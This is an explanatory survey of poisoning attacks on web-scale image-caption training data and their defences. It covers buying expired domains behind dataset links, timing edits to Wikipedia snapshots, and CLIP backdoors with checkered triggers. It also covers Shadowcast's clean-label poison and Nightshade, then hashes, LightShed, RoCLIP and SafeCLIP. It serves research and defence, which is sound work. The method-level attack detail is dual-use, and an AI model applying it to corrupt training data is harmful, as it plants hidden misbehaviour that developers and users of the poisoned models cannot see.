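An attack on a dataset's list of image links matters only if people still download from the list. To check whether they do, the team bought six expired domains per dataset, the three with the most images and three chosen at random, and logged requests for twelve months from August 2022. Their server returned a "not found" error for every image request, so nobody received poisoned data.

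The team's domains received about 15 million requests each month, many of them from ordinary crawlers. The team counted a dataset download only when a single IP address requested at least 90 percent of that dataset's images on their domains, including at least one from each of the six domains. At least half of that address's requests also had to be for those images. By this standard, they counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. The requests mostly came in the same random order as the rows of the published list, which is hard to explain unless the visitors were downloading the dataset.

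The true number of downloads is probably higher, since the method misses anyone who splits a download across several IP addresses, as well as most people who use a subset. The team found that users rarely download the billion-image datasets whole and instead take smaller subsets, which inherit the same image URLs and expired domains.

### A search for past attacks

For years, anyone could have carried out this attack, so the team looked for signs that someone had. They searched for domains that had changed owners since a dataset's release and now returned different images.

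Researchers had the original files for Conceptual Captions 3M and checked every domain with more than ten pictures. One domain fitted the pattern; a speculator had bought it and returned an advertisement for every picture. A bit-for-bit comparison of the files turned up two more candidates, but both still belonged to their original owners, who had let the registration lapse for a while and re-encoded the pictures.

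The search of LAION-400M was weaker because the team had only embeddings of the original pictures. They judged a picture modified if the cosine similarity between its old and new embeddings, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction, fell below 0.99. That flagged 175 million pictures within five months of release, across 4.1 million of the 5.6 million domains. They then inspected a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most modified pictures, and found nothing malicious. The results are decent evidence that nobody had attacked the smaller dataset on a large scale by then, but the search of LAION-400M could easily have missed an attacker with a few small domains.

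### A thousand copies of one picture

The attacker in this setting controls only the pictures, whereas earlier attacks on captioned images assumed control of the captions too. To test whether controlling the pictures was enough, the team trained a CLIP model on their own altered copy of LAION-400M. A CLIP model learns to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings, and it classifies a picture by choosing the candidate label whose embedding is closest to the picture's.

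"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" describes a targeted poisoning attack meant to make a model mistake an unrelated picture for an apple. The attack uses 1,000 captions that mention apples and belong to pictures on cheap expired domains, and replaces all of those pictures with the unrelated one. The model is then trained on the same picture paired with many different captions about apples. The replaced pictures make up 0.00025 percent of the dataset. A person who looked at one of these pairs would see that the picture and caption disagree, but hardly anyone checks because the dataset has 408 million pairs.

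The attack succeeded for six of the ten chosen pictures. All ten were tested in one model, because training a CLIP model at this scale is expensive. With only ten attempts, the 60 percent success rate is uncertain (a standard 95 percent interval runs from about 26 to 88 percent), and attempts within one model are not fully independent. The chosen labels each appeared in at least 1,000 captions on affordable domains. An attacker interested in a rare word might not find enough captions on domains for sale.

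In the same model, the researchers also tried to make the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion classify harmless pictures as pornographic. This time they replaced pictures whose captions LAION had marked as unsafe, again 1,000 for each target, and nine of the ten attempts worked. The twenty attacks together used about 20,000 pictures, or 0.005 percent of the dataset.

A developer who deletes duplicates after downloading would catch a thousand identical pictures, though an attacker could presumably vary the copies. Filtering out pairs whose picture and caption match poorly might also help, but only if the developer scores the match using the downloaded pictures. CommonPool's table includes a precomputed match score for each pair, and DataComp's own filtering scripts select pairs using those scores. The compilers computed them from the original pictures, so a replacement would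 pass whenever the original had.

### Timing an edit to a Wikipedia snapshot

The second attack in the paper targets text that the attacker can alter only briefly. Wikipedia forbids crawlers from scraping its live site and instead publishes complete copies, called snapshots, which many language models have trained on. English Wikipedia supplied over 75 percent of the words used to train BERT, an influential early model from Google. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but if the snapshot program copies an article before then, the vandalism stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues call timing an edit this way frontrunning.

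The timing is easier than it sounds. English Wikipedia makes snapshots on the 1st and the 20th of each month. Several programs share the work, each going through its portion of the articles in order of their identification numbers, at nearly the same speed every time. The whole job takes almost a day. An attacker can therefore predict the moment $\hat{t}_i$ at which a program will copy article $i$:

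$$\hat{t}_i = t_0 + (t_{i,\text{prev}} - t_{0,\text{prev}})$$

Here $t_0$ is the time the current snapshot began, $t_{0,\text{prev}}$ is the time the previous one began, and $t_{i,\text{prev}}$ is the time the program copied the article for the previous snapshot. If the program copied the article nine hours after the previous snapshot began, it will copy it about nine hours after the current one began. Wikipedia publishes the start time of each snapshot and the time of every edit, but not the time each article was copied. The team could narrow down the copying time by checking which edits had made it into the snapshot and which had just missed it. Most of their predictions were within about 30 minutes of their later estimate of the true time, and that estimate was uncertain by up to 27 minutes on average.

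The team then studied 18 months of edits to see how long bad ones last. About 32 percent of the reversals came more than an hour after the edit. An attacker has to edit the article before the program copies it, but late enough that volunteers don't have time to undo the edit. The team estimated that with the best timing, 6.5 percent of malicious edits would end up in the snapshot.

They were cautious in counting an edit as successful only if it came before the earliest possible copying time and survived until the latest, and in assuming a single attempt per article. But they picked the best timing with hindsight and ignored Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans on vandals. At a 6.5 percent success rate, getting 250 altered articles into a snapshot (the number of documents in the gibberish experiment) would take about 3,850 edits. The attacker would have to make them all within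 a day, because later snapshots lose whatever the volunteers have undone, and Wikipedia would very probably notice. Repeated edits to a few carefully chosen articles look far more feasible, and might be enough if the poison only has to state a false fact.

Smaller Wikipedias tended to be easier targets because their snapshots run faster and more predictably. Of the 35 other languages the team examined, 22 had a higher attack success rate than English. The median rate was 8.2 percent and the highest was 25.3 percent. Datasets in these languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia than English ones do. The team drew all of these figures from public records because it thought testing the attack by vandalising articles would be wrong.

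Wikipedia could defend itself by copying articles in random order. Volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so an edit made at a random moment in a 24-hour run would have roughly a one in ten chance of being in place when the article was copied. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot back for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. A full day would let volunteers catch 90 percent of vandalism, compared with 50 percent in five minutes. Neither measure does much to protect articles that few people watch, or to stop edits that look correct to a human editor. Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, acknowledged the vulnerability before the paper appeared, but the paper records no change to the snapshots.

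### Publishing a hash of every picture

Publishing a cryptographic hash of each picture is a much cleaner remedy for split-view poisoning. The compilers compute the hash, which changes if any bit of the file changes, when they first download the picture, and list it next to the address. Later users compute the hash of the file they receive and discard the picture if the two differ. Nobody knows how to make a different picture with the same hash under SHA-256, a standard hash function, so an attacker who buys the domain has no known way to get a replacement picture past the check, even if they know exactly how it works.

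The list of hashes is small. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so LAION-400M needs

$$408{,}000{,}000 \times 32 \text{ bytes} \approx 13 \text{ GB}$$

In a benchmark for *img2dataset*, 190 million images took up 5 terabytes after resizing. At that rate, LAION-400M's images would take up about 11 terabytes, and their hashes would add roughly 0.1% to that total.

An exact hash check also rejects many harmless images. Websites constantly re-encode, crop and resize their images, and any of these changes alters the hash. Carlini and colleagues compared the 2018 files of Conceptual Captions 3M with what the same addresses returned in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. They do not report how many of the other 1.8 million still looked the same to a person, but the search for past attacks had found only one domain in this dataset with both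 a new owner and new content, and it was showing advertisements. As a poison detector, an exact hash therefore has perfect recall against this attack and a false positive rate of about 62 percent on a five-year-old list, though the rate should be lower on a newer one.

Losing that many pictures may hurt less than it appears to. *DataComp* reports results for CLIP models trained on random portions of a pool of 1.28 billion pairs, with the total amount of training held fixed. Using a quarter of the pool instead of all of it lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, from 45.9 to 44.7 percent, and the average score over 38 tests from 43.7 to 43.4 percent. The relative loss was larger with a pool of 128 million pairs, where ImageNet accuracy fell from 17.6 to 15.5 percent. These results are only a rough guide, because pictures that fail a hash check are not a random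 selection, since some sites re-encode all their pictures and others none. Still, the results suggest that developers with very large lists can apply hash checks strictly without losing much accuracy.

Hashes also detect only changes made after the compilers downloaded the images. CommonPool's addresses and captions come from copies of the web made between 2014 and 2022, according to Hong and colleagues, and the compilers downloaded the images later. A domain could have expired and been bought by someone else in between, in which case the published hash would match the new owner's image. The attacker would have had to guess which addresses the compilers would use, which is harder than reading them from a finished list. Anyone who can alter the list can also alter its hashes, but a digital signature would reveal the change.

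### Hashes that tolerate small changes

A perceptual hash is meant to stay the same or nearly the same when somebody resizes or re-encodes a picture. A typical one shrinks the picture to a small grey version and records its broad pattern of light and dark. The user accepts a download if its hash differs from the published one in only a few bits. COYO-700M came with perceptual hashes from the start. Many of the 1.8 million changed pictures in Conceptual Captions 3M would presumably pass such a check.

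An attacker can exploit this tolerance by adjusting a poisoned picture until its perceptual hash matches that of the original. Because the hashes are public, the attacker can test as many adjustments as necessary offline. Carlini and colleagues cite several earlier studies that defeated perceptual hashes in this way, and conclude that switching to perceptual hashes would not meaningfully prevent the attack.

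They did not try it on training data, however, and the apple attack would take more work, because the attacker would need 1,000 versions of the target picture, each adjusted to match a different original. Each version would also have to resemble the target closely enough for the model to learn from it. It is unclear how much this would weaken the poison, and the team lists testing such looser checks as future work. For now, a perceptual hash is useful against careless attackers and advertising pages, but of the two, only an exact hash has a sound argument for working against an informed attacker.

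### What has changed since

The paper's reviewers objected that the attack works only on datasets that lack standard protection. The team replied that this described "every large scale dataset ever released in the last decade". That was a slight exaggeration, because FaceScrub and PubFig come with hashes, but few people checked them. For each dataset, only one of the six most popular download scripts could verify the hashes, and PubFig's users had to run that step separately.

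After hearing from the team, the maintainers of Conceptual Captions 3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B added SHA-256 hashes of the pictures. LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023, after a researcher found child sexual abuse material among the linked pictures, and released a cleaned version to replace it in August 2024. CommonPool has had a SHA-256 hash for every picture since 2023, and its compilers give data poisoning as the reason. Three other datasets that came out after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

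Most users will benefit from the hashes only if their download program checks them. About three quarters of the requests to the team's domains came from img2dataset, so the team wrote a hash-checking option for it. The option is still off by default in version 1.47.0, current in October 2026. The program computes and saves a SHA-256 hash of each picture it receives, but compares it with the published hash only on request. Its documentation recommends the check to users who want to be "extra safe" and warns that some of the rejected pictures are still good. DataComp's download script also uses img2dataset, and its instructions do not mention checking hashes. LAION-400M's maintainers likewise made the hashes optional. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to many people preferring an accurate model to a secure one.

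Smaller projects can avoid the problem by distributing the pictures themselves. *ScatSpotter* (2024), a dataset of photographs for detecting dog droppings, uses file-sharing networks that derive each file's address from its hash, so different content has a different address. Projects that still download pictures from lists of links often guard against accidents but not attackers. *Theia* (2026) rebuilt part of a dataset of disaster photographs from its links, using a program that rejected incomplete files and error pages returned in place of pictures, but a complete poisoned picture would pass both checks.

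No newer count of expired domains seems to exist. Newer figures are available for dead links, which are easier to count, but a dead link doesn't always mean an expired domain. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that about 10 percent of the LAION-5B links tested no longer worked. In *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026), 76.1 percent of 371.8 million links from DataComp still returned a file, so nearly a quarter failed. A link can fail because a site deleted one picture or blocked the download program, and neither makes the domain available to buy. The expired share of LAION-400M has probably grown beyond the 0.71 percent of 2022, given how much higher it was in older datasets. But some of those domains will have been bought by now, and a lookup that finds a working domain doesn't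 show whether its owner has changed.

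## Poisoned image-caption pairs

The apple attack on LAION-400M used 1,000 pairs for each target picture, and attacks on smaller datasets have worked with as few as three. Models trained on image-caption pairs are easy to poison partly because of how they learn to connect pictures with text.

### How a model learns from captions

CLIP has two encoders, one for pictures and one for text, which produce embeddings of the same length. During training, the software compares every picture in a batch with every caption. It then adjusts both encoders so that each picture's embedding moves closer to the embedding of its own caption and further from those of the other captions. Researchers call this contrastive training. For a batch of $N$ pairs, the loss (the quantity that training minimises) is

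$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{\exp(s_{jj}/\tau)}{\sum_{k}\exp(s_{jk}/\tau)}+\log\frac{\exp(s_{jj}/\tau)}{\sum_{k}\exp(s_{kj}/\tau)}\right]$$

where $s_{jk}$ is the cosine similarity between picture $j$ and caption $k$. The first fraction is close to 1 when picture $j$ fits its own caption much better than the other captions, and the second when caption $j$ fits its own picture much better than the other pictures. The number $\tau$, called the temperature, controls how much small differences in similarity count.

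Suppose a batch has three pairs and $\tau$ is 0.1. The first two are a cat picture captioned "a cat on a sofa" and a truck picture captioned "a red truck". The third is a particular photograph of a deer, which an attacker has captioned "a boy playing basketball". Partway through training, the cat picture might have a similarity of 0.8 with its own caption and 0.1 with the other two. Its first fraction is then about 0.998, so this pair barely changes the model. If the deer picture has a similarity of 0.1 with all three captions, its first fraction is only a third. The pull on a picture's embedding towards its caption is proportional to one minus this fraction, so it is more than 300 times as strong for the deer picture as for the cat picture.

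Clean pictures of other deer counteract this pull, because an encoder gives similar pictures similar embeddings. But no clean pair contains this exact photograph, so a handful of wrong pairs can make the encoder treat it as an exception. Changing how the model handles deer in general takes more poison, because the attacker has to outweigh all the clean pictures of deer.

### Pairs that visibly disagree

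Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, tested the single-photograph attack on Conceptual Captions 3M. They picked a random photograph and a random wrong label from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, then paired the photograph with some of the dataset's captions that contained the label. Three such pairs, a poison rate of 0.0001 percent, made the model choose the wrong label 40 percent of the time. In a dataset of 15 million pairs, 15 poisoned pairs (the same rate) worked 20 percent of the time. They measured success over 32 models, so the difference between the two datasets could be partly due to chance.

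The attacker needs a variety of captions. If the photograph always came with the same caption, training could reduce the loss by moving only the caption's embedding towards the photograph's. With many different captions about basketball, moving the photograph's embedding is easier. The attack also survives the removal of exact duplicates, because the attacker can make each copy a different file by adding a little random noise, which does not weaken the poison.

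To create a backdoor, Carlini and Terzis put a small checkered square in the corner of many different pictures and gave them all captions about the target label. With 300 such pictures, or 0.01 percent of the dataset, the attack success rate was 50 percent. The square dominated the embedding. Two unrelated pictures normally had a similarity of about 0.1, but this rose to 0.78 when both had the square. Neither attack lowered the models' accuracy on clean pictures by a statistically significant amount.

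The backdoor was less reliable when a separate classifier was trained on CLIP's embeddings than when CLIP was used to assign labels directly. For some models, the trigger worked only with direct labelling, and Carlini and Terzis could not explain why. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) traces several later attacks back to this work. These include attacks that optimise the trigger to shift embeddings directly, and attacks on federated learning, in which many parties train a shared model on their own data.

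### Search results for the wrong thing

Carlini and Terzis focused on the image encoder. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, Yang, He and colleagues (2022) asked whether the text encoder is vulnerable too, using image search as their example. A CLIP-based search engine returns the images whose embeddings are closest to the query's. The team fine-tuned OpenAI's released CLIP model on poisoned data and tried three attacks.

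The simplest attack makes captions about sheep retrieve one chosen picture of an aeroplane. A harder one makes them retrieve pictures of aeroplanes in general, including pictures not in the training data. A double attack does this for two pairs of classes at once. The table shows how often a target picture appeared in the top ten results, compared with a baseline of randomly chosen captions. The numbers of poisoned image-caption pairs for the double attack are calculated from the reported poison rates.

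| Dataset and attack | Poisoned pairs | Poison rate | Target in top ten | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr-PASCAL, one picture | 125 | 0.08% | 96.8% | 3.2% |
| Flickr-PASCAL, one class | 125 | 0.08% | 93.6% | 20.0% |
| Flickr-PASCAL, two classes | about 250 | 0.16% | 97.6% and 55.2% | 21.6% and 20.8% |
| COCO, one picture | 1,420 | 0.24% | 78.4% | 3.6% |
| COCO, one class | 1,420 | 0.24% | 51.6% | 11.6% |
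| COCO, two classes | about 3,100 | 0.52% | 60.4% and 51.6% | 12.0% and 3.2% |

These attacks needed far more poison than Carlini and Terzis's three pairs, as expected when the target is a whole class. Two other results fit the same explanation. When the team cut COCO to a half and then a quarter of its size but kept the poison rate at 0.24 percent, the attack worked about equally well with fewer poisoned pairs. The hardest class to redirect queries towards was "person". Many pictures with other labels also contain people, so there was much more clean data on people than the "person" label alone covered.

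To find out which medium is more vulnerable, the team froze one encoder at a time so that the poison could change only the other. Both versions of the attack worked. Poisoning only the image encoder gave the target class a better rank overall. On COCO, the best-placed target picture came 18th on average, compared with 23rd when only the text encoder was poisoned. Poisoning only the text encoder more often put a target picture first, in 3.2 percent of COCO searches compared with 0.8 percent. The differences are small, and poisoning both encoders mostly worked better than poisoning either alone. Image embeddings moved further than text embeddings during poisoning, but an attacker has little reason to prefer one medium.

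An attacker can make mismatched pairs without a model, so they don't have to guess which encoder the victim uses. Yang, He and colleagues got similar results with three versions of CLIP. Poison planted in another dataset, Visual Genome, also redirected searches on Flickr-PASCAL, where an aeroplane appeared in the top five results for 88.0 percent of sheep captions. But a filter that compares pictures with captions can catch most mismatched pairs.

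### Pictures that match their captions

In *Shadowcast*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024) attacked vision-language models, which respond in text to questions about pictures. Their poisoned pairs had no visible mismatch between image and caption. One of their goals was to make a model mistake Donald Trump for Joe Biden.

They started with photographs of Biden. A vision-language model described each photograph, and GPT-3.5 rewrote the description so that it mentioned Biden by name. They then altered the photograph's pixels so that its embedding came close to that of a photograph of Trump:

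$$\min_{x_p}\;\lVert F(x_p)-F(x_o)\rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x_p-x_d\rVert_\infty \le \tfrac{8}{255}$$

Here $F$ is the image encoder, $x_d$ is the original photograph of Biden, $x_o$ is a photograph of Trump and $x_p$ is the poisoned picture. The limit means that no colour value changes by more than about 3 percent of its range. A person sees Biden with a caption about Biden, but the rest of the model receives an embedding close to Trump's with the same caption, and learns to describe Trump as Biden. This is clean-label poison, made by the same feature-collision method that earlier researchers used on image classifiers.

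Xu and colleagues mixed poisoned pairs into 3,500 clean ones and used them to fine-tune LLaVA-1.5, an openly released model with 7 billion parameters. With 30 poisoned pairs, the attack success rate was above 60 percent. With 50, a poison rate of 1.4 percent, it was above 95 percent for the Trump and Biden task and above 80 percent for a task meant to make the model confuse two dashboard warning lights. The model's scores on two standard benchmarks hardly changed. Each poisoned picture took 86 seconds to make on one graphics card, so 50 would take a little over an hour.

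A model that writes sentences can also mislead people without naming the wrong object. In what Xu and colleagues call a persuasion attack, the poisoned model described junk food as nutritious, or video games as good for children's physical health. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to classify whether each answer conveyed the intended message, and its classifications matched human judgments 99 percent of the time. The video-game result is weaker evidence of the attack's effect, because the unpoisoned model already described video games as healthy for about half of the test pictures.

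When the team made the poison with a different model from the one they attacked, the attack succeeded less often but generally still worked. The exception was the junk food task with poison made on MiniGPT-v2, where adding more poisoned pairs did not consistently raise the success rate. Random cropping during training did not stop the attack. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, defeated it in only one of the four tasks, and the attacker could partly compensate by simulating compression while making the poison.

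LLaVA's developers freeze its image encoder during fine-tuning, which gave the attacker an important advantage because the target embedding stayed the same throughout. Xu and colleagues used only one small set of clean data, so their results don't show whether 50 poisoned pairs would be enough among 350,000 clean ones.

### Poison for image generators

Text-to-image generators such as Stable Diffusion learn to produce pictures from captions. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) wanted to make a generator draw cats when someone asks for a dog. They reasoned that an attacker's pairs only have to compete with the training pairs about dogs, not the whole training set. In LAION-Aesthetic, a dataset of 600 million pairs, the word "dog" appears in about 0.1 percent of captions. More than 92 percent of the nouns they counted each appear in fewer than 240,000 captions, or 0.04 percent.

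They tested this on four generators. They trained a small one from scratch on a million pairs and, as developers often do, updated three released models (Stable Diffusion V2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd) with 100,000 new pairs each. Simple mismatched pairs worked if there were enough of them. In the released models, 750 pairs gave an attack success rate of about 85 percent, and 1,000 gave more than 90 percent.

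Nightshade, their improved version, needs fewer pictures and hides the mismatch. The attacker first picks captions whose embeddings are closest to the word "dog", so that every example concentrates on the concept. Next, an existing generator draws typical cats, called anchor images. For each caption, the attacker takes the real dog photograph that came with it and adds a perturbation $\delta$, a slight change to its pixels, that minimises

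$$\lVert F(x+\delta)-F(x^{a})\rVert_2^2+\alpha\cdot\max\left(\lVert\delta\rVert_{\text{LPIPS}}-p,\;0\right)$$

where $x$ is the dog photograph, $x^a$ is a cat anchor and $F$ is the generator's image encoder. LPIPS estimates how different two pictures look to a person, and the second term penalises the attacker when that difference exceeds a budget $p$. The result still looks like a dog and still has a caption about a dog, but the generator learns to connect the word with the features of a cat.

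Typical, similar-looking anchors make the poison stronger because every poisoned pair pushes the model in nearly the same direction. Clean photographs of dogs vary so much that their effects partly cancel out. Shan and colleagues also tried making poison with Glaze, their earlier tool for hiding an artist's style from models, but it needed about 800 pictures, hardly fewer than plain mismatching needed.

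With 50 Nightshade pictures, the attack success rate was 70 to 80 percent, and with 200 it was above 84 percent. For the released models, 200 pictures are 0.2 percent of the new data. An attack counted as successful if a CLIP classifier did not recognise the requested concept in the generated picture. Successes therefore include wrong or garbled pictures as well as convincing cats. With unpoisoned generators, the classifier missed the concept less than 8 percent of the time. When the attacker made 200 pictures with one generator and the victim trained a different one, the success rate was 72 to 90 percent, compared with 87 to 96 percent when the two matched.

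The effect also spread to related words. After attackers used 200 pictures to poison one concept, Stable Diffusion XL failed 94 percent of the time on the closest concepts, such as "puppy" for "dog", and 5 percent of the time on distant ones. A user therefore can't easily avoid the poison by rephrasing the request. Poisoning "fantasy art" also damaged imitations of the fantasy painter Michael Whelan, whose name the attackers had not targeted.

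### How many pictures a real attack would need

The number of poisoned pictures an attack needs depends on how the victim model is trained. For the generator trained from scratch, the poison required rose in proportion to the clean data about the same concept and averaged about 2 percent of it. That model was trained on about 2,260 related pairs per concept, so 2 percent is about 45 pictures. The released models were originally trained on an average of 986,000 pairs per concept. If the same proportion held, poisoning that original training would take nearly 20,000 pictures per concept. A hundred pictures were enough in the experiments because the poison was added in a later update of only 100,000 clean pairs.

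Clean pictures of dogs directly counteract Nightshade's poisoned ones, and a larger dataset contains more of them. A rare trigger phrase in a language model attack appears in no clean document, so adding clean text doesn't teach the model anything different about it. This is why language models can need a nearly constant number of poisoned documents even though Nightshade needs more poisoned images as the dataset grows.

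Shan and colleagues also report that many attacks together can ruin a generator. After they poisoned 250 concepts in Stable Diffusion XL with 100 pictures each, it scored worse than an older kind of generator from 2017 on both picture quality and how well the pictures matched the request. At 500 concepts, its scores were close to those of random noise. However, poisoning 250 concepts took 25,000 pictures. If the update again contained 100,000 clean pairs, the poison rate was 20 percent, which few attackers could reach.

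After a successful poisoning attack, further training on clean data removes the effect only slowly. A copy of Stable Diffusion V2 poisoned with 500 pictures still had an attack success rate of 84 percent after training on another 200,000 clean pairs.

### Detecting and removing the perturbations

Shan and colleagues tried several defences against 300 Nightshade pictures per concept. A filter that compares pictures with captions caught 89 percent of simple mismatched pairs but only 47 percent of Nightshade pairs, with a false positive rate of 10 percent for both. The remaining 159 poisoned pictures were more than enough for the attack to succeed. Replacing every caption with one written by a captioning model lowered the attack success rate by less than 6 percentage points, because the model correctly described pictures of dogs as dogs and so restored the captions that the attack relies on.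 New captions would presumably work much better against visibly mismatched pairs.

They acknowledged that a developer might do better with a filter made specifically for Nightshade. Foerster and colleagues published something of this kind in 2025, called LightShed. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains how it works. LightShed relies on the fact that the perturbations from such tools are more regular than the pictures underneath. A network learns to ignore what a picture shows and to reconstruct only the perturbation, $\hat\delta$. The program then measures the entropy of $\hat\delta$, which is higher when its values vary more, and flags the picture if the entropy passes a threshold. An unaltered picture should produce an almost blank reconstruction. To clean a flagged picture, the program subtracts the reconstruction:

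$$x_{\text{clean}}=x-\hat{\delta}$$

According to the same source, LightShed accurately reconstructs the perturbations from several tools, including Glaze's and ones like Nightshade's. It also works on images that combine tools or were moderately edited afterwards. This suggests that existing tools use a fairly narrow range of patterns. Their developers could try less regular patterns that vary across the image, but a new detector could then learn those.

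Glaze has been through several such rounds. Researchers found they could weaken its perturbations by adding noise to pictures and enlarging them, or by purifying them with an image generator. According to *GLEAN* (2024), the Glaze team replied that both methods reduced picture quality, and released version 2.1 with more resistance to them. *GLEAN* then presents a removal network trained on version 2.1 and reports promising results.

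### Poison as self-defence for artists

Shan and colleagues intended Nightshade for artists and companies whose pictures developers use without permission. They point out that opting out depends on the developer's goodwill, since a crawler can ignore a website's instructions and the owner has no reliable way to find out. Poisoned pictures give developers a reason to honor those instructions. Owners only need to post enough of them that some reach a training set, and don't need to know who will scrape them. The team released Nightshade as a free program and reports 250,000 downloads in the first five days.

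The case for Nightshade doesn't depend on the poison staying hidden. If developers detect it and discard the pictures, the artists' work stays out of training, as they wanted. This is a good argument against tools that only detect poison, but LightShed also produces a cleaned picture that the developer can keep. A company with billions of pictures might still find it easier to discard the flagged ones, but someone who wants a particular artist's work has a strong reason to clean it.

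Artists are also at a disadvantage because they can't upgrade the protection on a copy that a crawler has already saved, while developers can wait for a better removal tool. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) reached the conclusion in its title by testing Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. These tools are meant to stop people from fine-tuning a generator on a particular person's pictures, so the paper is only indirect evidence about Nightshade. The researchers had to use Glaze's public program because the Glaze team declined to share a version with adjustable settings. Such secrecy may slow down people who want to remove the protection, but it also makes the protection harder for outsiders to test.

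Nightshade may also disappoint artists who expect it to protect their own style, because it corrupts a concept in a shared generator, and one artist's portfolio may be too small to do that alone. Shan and colleagues suggest that owners coordinate on which concepts to poison. The damage would then affect everyone who uses the generator, including people who had no part in the scraping. People who aren't defending their own work could also use the technique.

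Nightshade is probably most useful for deterring developers who update their models on small amounts of freshly scraped data without filtering it carefully. It is much less of a threat to large training runs, even without LightShed, because the poisoned images have to outweigh the clean data.

### Training that resists poison

Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, developed RoCLIP to make contrastive training itself safer. In every third pass through the data, RoCLIP replaces each picture's caption with the most similar one from a changing pool of random captions, equal in size to 2 percent of the dataset. A photograph of a deer whose false caption mentions a truck will probably get a caption about deer or something unrelated, which weakens the false connection. RoCLIP also augments the data by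 randomly cropping, recolouring and blurring pictures and changing words in captions.

The RoCLIP experiments used a million image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions, including 800 poisoned pairs (0.08 percent) that matched 16 photographs with 50 false captions each. Of the 16 attacks, 15 succeeded against ordinary CLIP training and 2 against RoCLIP. RoCLIP also cut the success rate of a backdoor using 150 pictures (0.015 percent) from 78 percent to zero.

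The team says that RoCLIP doesn't harm performance, but its own results only partly support this. With a separate classifier trained on the embeddings, accuracy improved on nine of ten datasets. When the model chose between labels directly, accuracy fell on seven of the ten, including a drop from 9.6 to 6.6 percent on ImageNet. The improvements came mostly from augmentation. In a smaller experiment with a separate classifier, ordinary CLIP scored 62.1 percent on CIFAR-10, a simple image-recognition test. Augmentation alone raised this to 72.9 percent, and adding the caption pool lowered it to 67.1. Augmentation alone also cut the success rate of targeted poisoning from 75 to 12.5 percent, and adding the pool reduced it to zero.

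The same researchers introduced SafeCLIP in *Better Safe than Sorry* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023). SafeCLIP tries to separate suspicious pairs before the model learns from them. For the first five passes through the data, it trains the image and text encoders separately, so that similar pictures cluster together and similar captions cluster together, but the model doesn't learn which picture goes with which caption. It then makes one pass of ordinary contrastive training with a very low learning rate, after which most clean pairs are more similar than the poisoned ones. A statistical model divides the similarities into two overlapping groups, and SafeCLIP puts a pair in the safe set only if it has at least a 90 percent probability of belonging to the high-similarity group.

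SafeCLIP uses ordinary contrastive training only on the safe pairs. The encoders continue to learn from the other pictures and captions separately. In the million-pair dataset, the safe set initially held 11.4 percent of the data and had a poison rate of 0.000375 percent, compared with 0.05 percent (about 500 pairs) in the full dataset. After each pass, SafeCLIP sorts the pairs again and enlarges the safe set by one percentage point.

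The table gives results from the SafeCLIP experiments. The accuracy figures come from models trained on Conceptual Captions 3M, where the targeted attacks poisoned 0.05 percent of the pairs, or about 1,500. The blended backdoor mixes a faint pattern into the whole picture.

| Measure | Ordinary CLIP | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted poisoning success, Conceptual Captions 3M | 93.75% | 0% | 0% |
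| Targeted poisoning success, Visual Genome | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Blended backdoor success, Visual Genome | 90.3% | 9.6% | 5% |
| ImageNet accuracy, choosing labels directly | 19.4% | 5.8% | 18.2% |
| ImageNet accuracy, separate classifier | 33.2% | 21.8% | 34.3% |
| Average change over ten datasets, choosing labels directly | – | −9.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Average change over ten datasets, separate classifier | – | −8.3 points | +0.5 points |

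RoCLIP's results are much worse here than in its own paper. The later experiments used its stronger setting, which replaces captions in every second pass, and trained it for 24 passes, compared with 48 for the other models. The researchers stopped early because longer training made RoCLIP easier to poison. The comparison therefore fairly measures how much performance RoCLIP loses when it has to resist a strong attack, but it probably overstates the loss against a weak one.

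SafeCLIP's main drawback is computing time. Each of the early passes takes as long as an ordinary one, and sorting the pairs adds about a tenth to each later pass. Its average accuracy is encouraging, but the models tested are small by current standards. The largest dataset had three million pairs, less than a hundredth of LAION-400M, and these experiments don't show how much computing time the method would need at that scale.

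The SafeCLIP team considered attackers who know about the defence. It tested an attack that puts triggers on pictures with correct captions to corrupt the stage in which the image encoder trains alone. SafeCLIP kept 94.5 percent of these pictures out of the safe set, and the attack never succeeded. The team dismissed another attack, which blends two pictures in varying proportions, with an argument but no test. None of the five attacks in its main comparison used pictures like those of Shadowcast or Nightshade, which are altered to move their features towards another concept. An attacker using such pictures could also try to make each one similar enough to its caption for the pair to enter the safe set early.

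### Repairing a poisoned model

A developer who discovers poisoning after training can try to repair the model. Yang, He and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned CLIP model on clean pairs from Visual Genome. After 50 batches of 128 pairs, the share of sheep captions that retrieved an aeroplane in the top ten fell from 93.6 to 3.2 percent. After the full repair, ordinary image searches improved on COCO but got slightly worse on Flickr-PASCAL. There, the right picture appeared in the top ten 95.4 percent of the time, compared with 97.1 percent for a model that had never been poisoned. The repair may have been easy because the poison entered during a short fine-tuning of a previously clean model.

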